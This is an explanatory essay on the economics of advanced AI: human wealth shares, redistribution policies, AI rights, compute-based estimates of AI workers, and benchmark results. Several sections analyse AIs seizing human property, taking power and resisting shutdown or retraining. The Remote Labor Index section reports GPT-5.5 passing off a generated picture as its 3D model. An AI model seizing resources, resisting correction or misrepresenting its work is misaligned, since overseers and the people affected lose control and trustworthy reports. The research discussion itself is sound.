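In a 2016 review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan complained that the book used lurid language to describe a bright future, in which humans would be retired but hold most of the wealth. He thought people would stay in charge of business and politics as long as AIs were psychologically like robots. But he did not believe Hanson's growth forecast, and wrote that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone in a month.

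People who own nothing could also live well if governments kept redistributing as they do now. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that government spending already reaches half of national output in some places. If output is $50,000 a person each year and the government pays out a fifth of it equally, everyone gets $10,000. If output then rises a hundredfold and the rules stay the same, everyone gets $1 million. Shulman expected democracies to redistribute more than they do today, but he was much less confident about dictatorships, which would no longer need their citizens' work or taxes.

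### A smaller share of a larger economy

People could own a shrinking part of the economy and still get richer. Suppose people own everything at first. The economy then grows 10% a year, but human wealth grows only 5% because AIs that can hold property keep the rest of the gains. If growth compounds continuously, the human share after t years is e^(−0.05t), or about 8% after 50 years. By then the economy has grown nearly 150-fold and human wealth about twelvefold.

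The same gap of five percentage points would be much worse for people in a slower economy. If each year the economy grew 4% and human wealth shrank 1%, the human share would again be about 8% after 50 years, but people would have lost about 40% of what they started with. So we can't tell from the share alone how well people would live.

People's share of total wealth matters more for things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy grew, people whose wealth had grown twelvefold could buy only about 8% as much land as before. Those who had sold their land could afford many machine-made goods but still struggle to pay for a garden.

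Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider an economy where AIs own some of the machines, people own the rest, and the AIs respect people's property. Both AIs and people invest, but the human part of the economy grows more slowly, so its share gradually falls towards zero. Inequality among people might even decline, since they would all belong to the slower-growing part.

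If someone owned a share of every company, old and new, her wealth would grow with the economy, less whatever she spent. But that may be hard to do. A commenter on an essay by Trammell and Patel drew on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* to argue that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs would know better than people which kinds to buy. People who held shares only in older companies would then fall behind, as a family with all its money in canals would have when the railways came.

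### Who owns capital now

A more immediate problem is that most people own very little. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and his co-authors quote American figures from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025): 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the bottom half own 1%.

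If everyone's income came from shares, and people owned them in today's proportions, the average person in the bottom half would get 2% of the national average income. A tenfold rise in output would give that person a fifth of today's average income, and a hundredfold rise would give them twice today's average. This group could eventually do well, but only after a long time being very poor. The 42% of Americans who own no shares would get nothing, however large the economy became.

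Many of these people own a house. Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would make a cheap house rise much in value, because nobody needs it to make chips, robots or power. Most of its price comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Trammell and Patel also expect inequality to keep growing. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A carpenter with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners added capital, each unit of it earned less and workers earned more. Robots that could use the hammers would remove this limit.

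If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient would be even higher if the rich kept saving more and earning higher returns. The rich can also buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors can't, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back, because there would be no wages to save from.

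The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that this forecast leaves out the most likely part of the story. Capital's share of income could rise from 30% to 70% and then stop. For it to reach 100%, either machines must replace people perfectly at everything, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new investment no matter how much capital there already is. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet. If savers want 4% a year and a chip loses 30% of its value each year because better ones come out, the chip has to earn 34% a year before anyone will buy it.

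Albrecht's objection matters most for policy. Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on 4% after tax and the government takes half of the return. Companies will then build only machines that earn at least 8% before tax. While machines still need human workers, fewer machines mean lower wages, so a tax meant to help workers could hurt them. Trammell and Patel are writing about full automation, when this harm would largely disappear, so both sides could be right, but about different decades. However, if a government waits for full automation before taxing capital heavily, the owners may already have moved their capital elsewhere.

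### Ways to share the income

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in a simple model where production needs physical machines and a person or AI software to direct them. Under full automation, anyone with the hardware can run another copy of the software, so software becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck. If a hundred competing programs can operate a warehouse robot, none of their makers can charge much, and nearly all of what the robot earns goes to its owner. The researchers conclude that only policies spreading the ownership of hardware, or the income from it, would reduce inequality for long.

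| Policy | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Everyone holds shares that pay part of the income from capital | People must not be able to sell their shares or buy up other people's |
| Basic income from taxes on capital or compute | The government taxes owners and pays everyone the same amount | Owners can move their capital abroad |
| Permits for compute and robots | Companies bid for the right to build, and the government shares out the proceeds | Countries have to agree on a limit and monitor it |
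| Taxes on land and energy | Owners or users pay, and the government shares out the proceeds | Natural resources earn only about 5% of income |
| Tax on consumption | Buyers pay, and the government shares out the proceeds | It misses output that AIs use for their own purposes |
| Tax on the use of AI software | AI companies pay for each token | It raises little once software is cheap |

How much a basic income closes the gap between rich and poor depends on who pays for it, because everyone receives the same amount. Suppose a country of 100 people has $100 million of capital that earns $10 million a year. A 20% tax on that income would give each person $20,000 a year. An equal share in a fund that owns 20% of the capital would give each person the same amount.

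If the capital grows tenfold, the fund pays each person $200,000 without any new law, while a basic income fixed at $20,000 stays there unless the government raises it. Growiec and his co-authors expect capital owners to lobby against such increases, which is one reason they think universal basic capital would work better. They also cite an argument that handing out shares in AI companies early would insure people against uncertainty about how AI will develop and reduce the need for high taxes later.

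The model's main weakness is that it leaves out market power. If only one company's software could run the robots well, that company could charge the robots' owners most of the income the robots produced. A tax on AI software would then raise a lot of money, and sharing out the hardware would achieve little. Growiec and his co-authors accept that income from AI software may rise sharply for a while before it falls. The model also contains no land or energy, so they can only suggest that taxes on land and energy would work much like a tax on capital.

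Capital can move to escape a tax more easily than people can. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. The investor leaves the old machines where they are but puts all new investment into the other country. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one after around a decade, compared with no more than a year at a return of 100%. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they wouldn't need a skilled local workforce. Growiec and his co-authors think permits would be harder to evade than taxes, since companies would have to pay before they built anything.

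Land is attractive to tax because it can't move. Shulman suggested that once natural resources were the only limit on industry, governments could auction them with little harm to the economy. He imagined a person who could earn $500,000 a year from work but would get $100 million from the public's share of the resources. Trammell and Patel object that a government can't collect more than the resources earn. Those earnings are about 5% of income today and might stay low for a long time.

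These views can be reconciled. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 5% of it would be five times today's total output, and dividing that equally would give everyone five times today's average income. A resource tax could therefore prevent poverty in a rich automated economy, but the owners of the other 95% would still be far richer than everyone else.

### Land that people may not sell

Korinek and Stiglitz proposed protecting people's access to resources directly. People already own land and other resources in fixed supply. If the law stopped people from transferring these to AIs, people could keep using them however high prices rose. Korinek and Stiglitz called the result a kind of human "reservation" in a world dominated by AIs. Energy needs a different rule because people use it up, so each person would get a permanent right to a certain amount each year. The government could also pay people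 an income and adjust it regularly to keep pace with land and energy prices.

The ban would have to be strict, because selling could look sensible to each family. A field that earns $1,000 a year is worth $10,000 to an owner who wants a 10% return. An AI that accepts 2% would value it at $50,000. If the AI could also earn five times as much from the land, for example by covering it with solar panels, it would value the field at $250,000. The family would find it hard to refuse 25 times what they think the field is worth, and their neighbours would get similar offers. Once most families had sold their fields, the money would buy less food.

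A ban on sales also has drawbacks. A farmer who can't sell her land can't use it as security for a loan, and a family that wants to move can't sell the field it would leave behind. Owners could get round the ban almost completely by granting 99-year leases, so the law would have to limit leases as well. The ban also wouldn't help people who own no land, unless the government first gave them some. Under universal basic capital, people can't sell their shares either, so they would also be tempted to sell and would probably look for loopholes.

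### Whether fast minds would leave property alone

All of these arrangements assume that somebody enforces the law. At Econlib, Caplan was optimistic only about robot-like AIs. If AIs were psychologically like people, he expected them to do terrible things to the first generation of humans who met them. These AIs would think so fast that a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would become a very high risk within one human lifetime. He expected the danger to rise as the AIs developed their own identity and social networks while living beside a rich minority that no longer contributed anything.

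Caplan gave no figures, but an example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the AIs have a 1% chance of seizing human property in each subjective year, meaning each year as they experience it. At human speed, the chance of a seizure within one calendar year is 1%. At 1,000 times human speed, it is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996%, and a seizure becomes more likely than not after 25 days. To keep the risk at 1% per calendar year, the risk per subjective year would have to be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

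The calculation assumes an independent 1% risk in each subjective year. That would make sense if the danger came from arguments and plots among the AIs, which would unfold at the speed of their thoughts. It makes less sense if the AIs would need robots, weapons or control of power stations, because those take calendar time to build or capture.

The effect of speed also depends on what the 1% stands for. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the AIs will never want to take anything from people, and a 1% chance that they will do so at the first opportunity. The total risk is then 1%, however fast they think and however long people wait. Fast AIs could also use their extra time to settle disputes or stop a plot by some of their number. So multiplying the risk by the full speed gives something close to a worst case, though running faster probably raises the risk per calendar year.

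### A world where the strong can take

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans started from the opposite assumption, that no law protects anyone. He used a model called the jungle, in which everyone has a certain strength and can take everything from anyone weaker. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources ends up with all of them.

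But an AI designed to make paperclips (the standard example of a harmless goal that turns dangerous) would begin with no strength and have to spend resources to gain it. Suppose people are ranked by strength, and each has $1 million that the AI can take once it is stronger than they are. If overtaking the next person always costs $600,000, each theft pays for the next, and the AI continues until it has everything. If the cost rises above $1 million halfway up the ranking, the AI stops there and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property. In this model, people's safety depends on how quickly the cost of gaining strength rises.

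Gans then argued that the AI might not try to gain power at all. He assumed that an AI can gain power only by building another AI that specialises in gaining it. The new AI would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it could take the maker's resources too. A paperclip AI that could foresee this would not build it. It would stay weak, trade for its metal, and leave people no worse off.

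This result depends on the AI being unable to increase its own power while keeping its goals. Gans acknowledged that the danger returns if it can, and wrote that the paper was not a call for complacency. It is also a little odd to rely on AIs to refuse a gamble that AI companies are taking now by building ever more capable systems without knowing how to ensure that these systems stay under control. The model also leaves out alliances. A thousand weak people can stop one strong thief, which is roughly what courts and police forces do, but AIs could also form an alliance against people.

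### Trading with AIs that have rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make AIs less likely to attack by giving them something to lose. Today an AI is its developer's property. If its goals match the developer's by 40%, and a replacement's would match by 80%, the developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. An AI capable of long-term planning would expect this and have a reason to resist, which would give people another reason to act first.

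In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

Punishing AIs for bad behaviour wouldn't help much, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to fear. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew more capable, and it would benefit AIs only at people's expense.

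They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use for its own goals. Courts couldn't enforce a promise between the two sides never to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But they can enforce billions of small trades, each of which makes both sides a little richer. Suppose years of trade raise the value of peace from 3 to 10 for each side. An AI that expects people to stay peaceful would then get 10 from peace and only 4 from attacking.

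With these numbers, an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, and each side also has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still happen. Their argument also depends on people having something worth buying. They think comparative advantage could keep human work useful for much longer than many people expect, but if that work stopped being useful, AIs might gain more from taking people's land than from trading with them.

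These rights would also remove the condition that protects people's rents in Korinek's model, since an AI that can keep its earnings can save them, buy land and become richer than the people it trades with. People might accept this if the alternative were a serious risk of losing everything. A 1% risk per calendar year adds up to about 40% over 50 years. Most people would probably prefer ending up with 8% of the economy and twelve times their present wealth, as in the earlier example, to taking that risk, provided they still had somewhere to live.

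*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AIs permanently own their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the compute they need to exist. AIs would then have a reason to uphold the law, because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. Gans likewise suggested that AIs might follow property rules without outside enforcement if they gained more from being safe than from stealing. This mutual protection may be the best reason to expect fast and powerful AIs to respect property, but a law that protects AIs from one another need not protect people, just as medieval lords respected one another's land titles while denying their serfs any.

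Critics worry that such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance people's rights against public safety, and that a shutdown procedure could work at least as well with AI rights as without them. Due process takes time, though, and a week in court would last nearly twenty years for an AI running at 1,000 times human speed.

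### What digital minds could claim

If AIs can have experiences that matter morally, people's property might also look unfair. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways a digital mind might get more well-being than a person from the same resources. It might need much less energy, live through many subjective years in one calendar year, or enjoy pleasures more intense than any human can feel. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would be hard to justify giving it to the person. If digital minds had the vote, they could also become a large majority of voters and rewrite the property laws.

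Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy both sides almost completely. If digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and people got 0.01%, someone who wants the greatest total well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. People might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so large. If it were a million times its present size, 0.01% would still be a hundred times everything people have today.

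The bargain would be hard to sustain once people are a tiny and slow minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to keep the arrangement, including when they design their successors. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure whether it would be right to build minds that are certain to consent. Parents teach their children to respect property and their elders, but many people would object if parents edited their children's genes to guarantee that respect.

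## How many AI workers today's chips can run, and at what cost

Restrepo's limit on workers' share of income and the pay of Smith's human doctor both depend on how scarce compute is. Researchers' rough estimates of how many AI workers the world's chips could run, and what each would cost, differ by factors of ten or more.

Nearly all of these estimates start from the same division:

number of AI workers = capacity of the available chips / capacity that one AI worker uses

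Researchers then adjust for hours, speed and quality. Suppose a million chips can each run ten AI workers. Working nonstop, those ten million workers put in as many hours as 42 million people on a 40-hour week. If they work three times as fast as people but only a third of their output is usable, they match 42 million people. If they work at human speed and a third of their output is usable, they match 14 million.

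A chip's memory, rather than its calculations per second, often limits how many AI agents it can run. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, changing a line and running a test, and at each step the model has to take account of everything that came before. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the record ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has gone over about five million tokens in total. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models, used 7.3 trillion tokens, mostly for rereading, compared with 1.4 trillion for people.

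To avoid repeating the same calculations at every step, the chip stores their results in what engineers call a KV cache. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) gives its size in bytes as:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × sessions × bytes per number

For a model with 60 layers, 8 heads, a head dimension of 128 and one byte per number, a session with 100,000 tokens of history takes up about 12 gigabytes. If a chip has 300 gigabytes of memory and the model itself fills 100, the chip has room for 16 such sessions, or eight if the histories are twice as long. The number of AI workers a chip can run at once therefore depends on how long their tasks are.

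The sessions must fit into memory and also run fast enough to be useful. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed.

### From OpenAI's chips to human workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on the tasks its models could do. It based the estimate on tokens rather than memory.

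Epoch estimated from press reports that the chips OpenAI used to run its models were equivalent to 480,000 H100s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch assumed that these would run at only 5% to 30% of their maximum speed, or about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token. That gives very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

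Epoch checked this against how much people used the model. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and other companies' software might add another 4 trillion. Epoch combined the two approaches to estimate a total of about 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder, because estimates of how many tokens a day's work takes vary widely. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for something that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would do the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people.

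Epoch's median estimate was 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Shulman's method of comparing chips with the computing power of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers from the same hardware. So the number of chips is probably the least uncertain part of the estimate.

OpenAI has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and over that year it split its compute roughly evenly between running models and research, which includes training. Applying the same method to half of the year-end total, or 870,000 H100s, would give about 13 million workers.

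### Memory shipped through 2027

A newer estimate, in an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, covers the whole industry. Jason Li calculated that the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains the method. Li based the estimate on high-bandwidth memory because it is the scarcest part of an AI chip. He worked out how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalents, the shipments could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

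Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model that anyone can download, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. That is more than twice the roughly 3.5 billion people in the world who have a job.

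| Estimate | AI workers running at once | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's chips in 2025 | Not estimated | 7 million, by tokens |
| Li and Bye, best models, memory shipped through 2027 | 33 million to 171 million | 140 million to 700 million, by hours |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro, same memory | 1.9 billion | 8 billion, by hours |

If these agents could do every job and got as much done in an hour as a person, the best models would add 4% to 20% to the world's labour. Under Restrepo's limit, people could then still receive between 83% and 96% of income. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, people could receive at most about 30%. Whether compute will still be scarce after 2027 therefore depends heavily on which model is good enough for the work.

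Li's totals apply only if all the hardware runs agents. Li and Bye note that data-centre construction could delay its use, and some chips will fail or never be switched on. AI companies will also keep many chips for training and experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most of it served other companies and other kinds of AI.

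To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assume that a fifth of the hardware runs agents for paying customers. At that share, about 7 million to 34 million agents would run at once, working as many hours as 28 million to 144 million full-time workers. A company could also concentrate its agents on one project. In Dean's forecast, a million AI researchers working at 50 times human speed use only 6% of one company's compute.

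Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Estimates that count only calculations per second would have missed much of this growth.

### The price and speed of an agent-hour

Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the agents would work 58 billion to 300 billion hours a year. Customers would therefore pay $45 for an hour of an agent's time if revenue and hours are both at the low end of their ranges, and $18 if both are at the high end. Combining the low end of one range with the high end of the other gives $9 or $92. The earlier figure of $11.50 an hour for GPT-5.6 Sol covered only the text the model writes.

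An American software engineer might earn $50 to $100 an hour, so running an agent for an hour usually costs less, though not vastly less. But the agent may get more or less done in that hour than the engineer would.

At 80 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol writes nearly ten times as fast as a person thinks, which Epoch puts at 380 words a minute. But if it needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it would take between 21 minutes and three and a half hours to do what a person does in an hour, so its running speed would be between 0.3 and 3 times a person's. The text it wrote in that time would cost $4 to $40. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task, which would make them faster and cheaper than this.

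How much AI workers can produce also depends on the kind of work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the blog 01.me, estimates that the whole world could run only 6.8 million digital employees. It assumes that each does 10 to 100 times as much text and code work as a person, so together they would match 68 million to 680 million people. But when an agent has to click through the menus of ordinary desktop software, it is no faster than a person and may be slower. It needs 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, has to wait for each screen to load, and responds more slowly as the task goes on.

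For tasks that GPT-5 could complete, Epoch's 2025 comparison favoured AI more than the hourly prices suggest. GPT-5 used $1 to $10 worth of tokens to do an hour's worth of human debugging, which cost $50 to $100 in wages.

### How fast the price is falling

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye tracked over time the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, the sciences and games of skill such as chess.

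In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a drop of more than 700-fold. That was unusually fast; prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year in games.

The price of a new level of performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early drop is steeper because a company can charge a premium until a competitor has an equally good model. If an agent costs $45 an hour today and prices fall at the average rate, equally good work would cost about $3.50 an hour in a year. At 32% a quarter, it would cost a little under $10.

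Other researchers have measured slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for improvements in quality, prices fell by 52% a year, close to the drop Roodman and Bye found in a single quarter.

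The two studies probably differ so much because Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, whereas Zhu's index covers many models, including ones that are poor value. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points, enough to turn a 52% fall into a fall of 21% or 70%, depending on the direction of the shift.

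Another problem, which a reader raised in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, is that AI companies have been selling at a loss and covering it with investors' money. Some of the fall in price could therefore be a temporary subsidy, though neither study shows how much.

### What a finished task costs

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models generate long reasoning text before answering, so the number of tokens per task rose faster than the price per token fell. The extra tokens may produce better results.

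Somebody also has to check the work. Suppose an agent does a task for $5 and an engineer who earns $80 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing it. The total is $25, including $20 for the engineer's time. If the agent became 13 times cheaper, the total would fall only to about $20.40. If half of the agent's attempts failed, each success would take two attempts and two reviews on average, and would cost $50 at today's price. That is still less than the $80 it would cost for the engineer to do the task herself in an hour, but the saving is much smaller than the price of tokens alone would suggest. Another commenter on the article called the cost of checking the price of trust, and expected it to fall far more slowly than the price of thought.

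The counts of AI workers give equal weight to hours in which an agent goes wrong and hours in which it succeeds. In Epoch's own tests in November 2026, even the best models fell short of what it expects of an employee. The counts also rest on the assumption that someone can divide the work into millions of pieces and put the results back together. Trammell argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of doing this could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

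Demand for so many agents is also uncertain. If AI developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion at the end of 2027, according to Li and Bye. At today's prices, that would pay for only 4% to 8% of the compute Li and Bye expect by then. Unless demand grows faster, developers would have to cut prices or leave chips idle, and Li and Bye acknowledge that there could be a glut of agents.

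Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes the opposite possibility, in which demand for tokens exceeds the supply of chips. The best models would then become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. Employers might keep paying nearly as much for an agent running the best model as for a person, but could get one as good as last year's best for a few dollars an hour.

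## What fast, continuous AI work has achieved so far

Millions of agents running day and night matter only if they do useful work. The most direct evidence comes from the few tests that give people and AIs the same problem and the same amount of time.

### People and AIs against the clock

*RE-Bench*, a METR study by Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues (2024), tested human experts and AI agents on seven open-ended problems in AI research. One was to make a program run faster on an AI chip, and another was to predict from small experiments how best to train a larger model. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents were built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, two of the best models of that year. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 meant matching a strong solution prepared by the researchers.

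With two hours in total, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several separate attempts. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained far less from the later hours, so even an AI that never slept would have lost a long contest in 2024.

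Those models are now several generations old. METR has since added the RE-Bench problems to a larger collection of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates an AI by the length of task it can do, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each AI six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success is:

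p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the AI succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added that December, reached nearly five hours. By early 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models of late 2026 are probably beyond the range that METR can measure reliably, so their actual horizons are unknown.

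A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, which METR attributes largely to their taking fewer steps. This is the closest thing to a measured running speed, and it is far below the 50 times human speed in *AI 2027*. Including time spent on failed attempts would lower it further.

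GPT-5's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with only some of the tasks that an AI gets wrong. If half of single attempts succeed, unlimited attempts with a perfect way to check the answers would raise the success rate to about two thirds. Running the AI for longer or running more copies would not help with the remaining third.

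METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a test that a computer can score. The professionals whose times METR used as the human baseline had no background on the project, so someone who already knew it would be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Freelance work

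The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a messier test that measures how often an AI's work on freelance projects is good enough for a paying client. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. In total, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project, and were worth over $140,000.

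When the index appeared in 2025, the best AI matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8 and well over twice that of GPT-5.5. Each AI had up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI criticised its work and sent it back for changes, so lack of time doesn't explain most of the failures. Stronger models have come out since.

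Projects that took people longer were no harder for the AIs, whereas METR found that longer software tasks were harder for them. The models still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some drawing and coding work that takes people hours. At least in freelance work, whether an AI can do a job depends more on the kind of job than on its length.

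The researchers also tried replacing their human judges with an AI. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made by an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude block, which a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A client who ordered all 240 projects from Fable 5 would have to inspect about six for each one worth keeping. At the test's limit of $150 a project, each acceptable result could cost up to $950, while the average professional charged under $600.

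### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The most impressive result of fast AI work so far is in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can ever reach infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it.

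According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them this solution, and used the company's Codex software to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had the proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

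If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or nearly 490 years at 1,800 hours a year. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would average about 41 tokens per second each over that time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

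Copies can divide up the search for a proof, even if each step of the proof depends on the one before and so, in principle, the steps can't be worked on in parallel. Thousands of agents can try different routes at once, and all of them can switch when one route looks promising. This makes large numbers of copies more useful for hard thinking than Amdahl's law suggests if applied only to the finished proof. It is unclear how much more useful, because OpenAI has not reported how long a hundred or a thousand agents would have taken on the same problem.

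The 88 hours also followed years of human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed the general method, which builds a breakdown from an infinite series of layers. By 2023 they had it working for frictionless fluids, but only with an outside force too irregular to meet the prize's conditions. Quanta Magazine describes the AI's contribution as overcoming that last obstacle.

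The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results hours earlier with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. He appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work he did using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the work helped improve its models.

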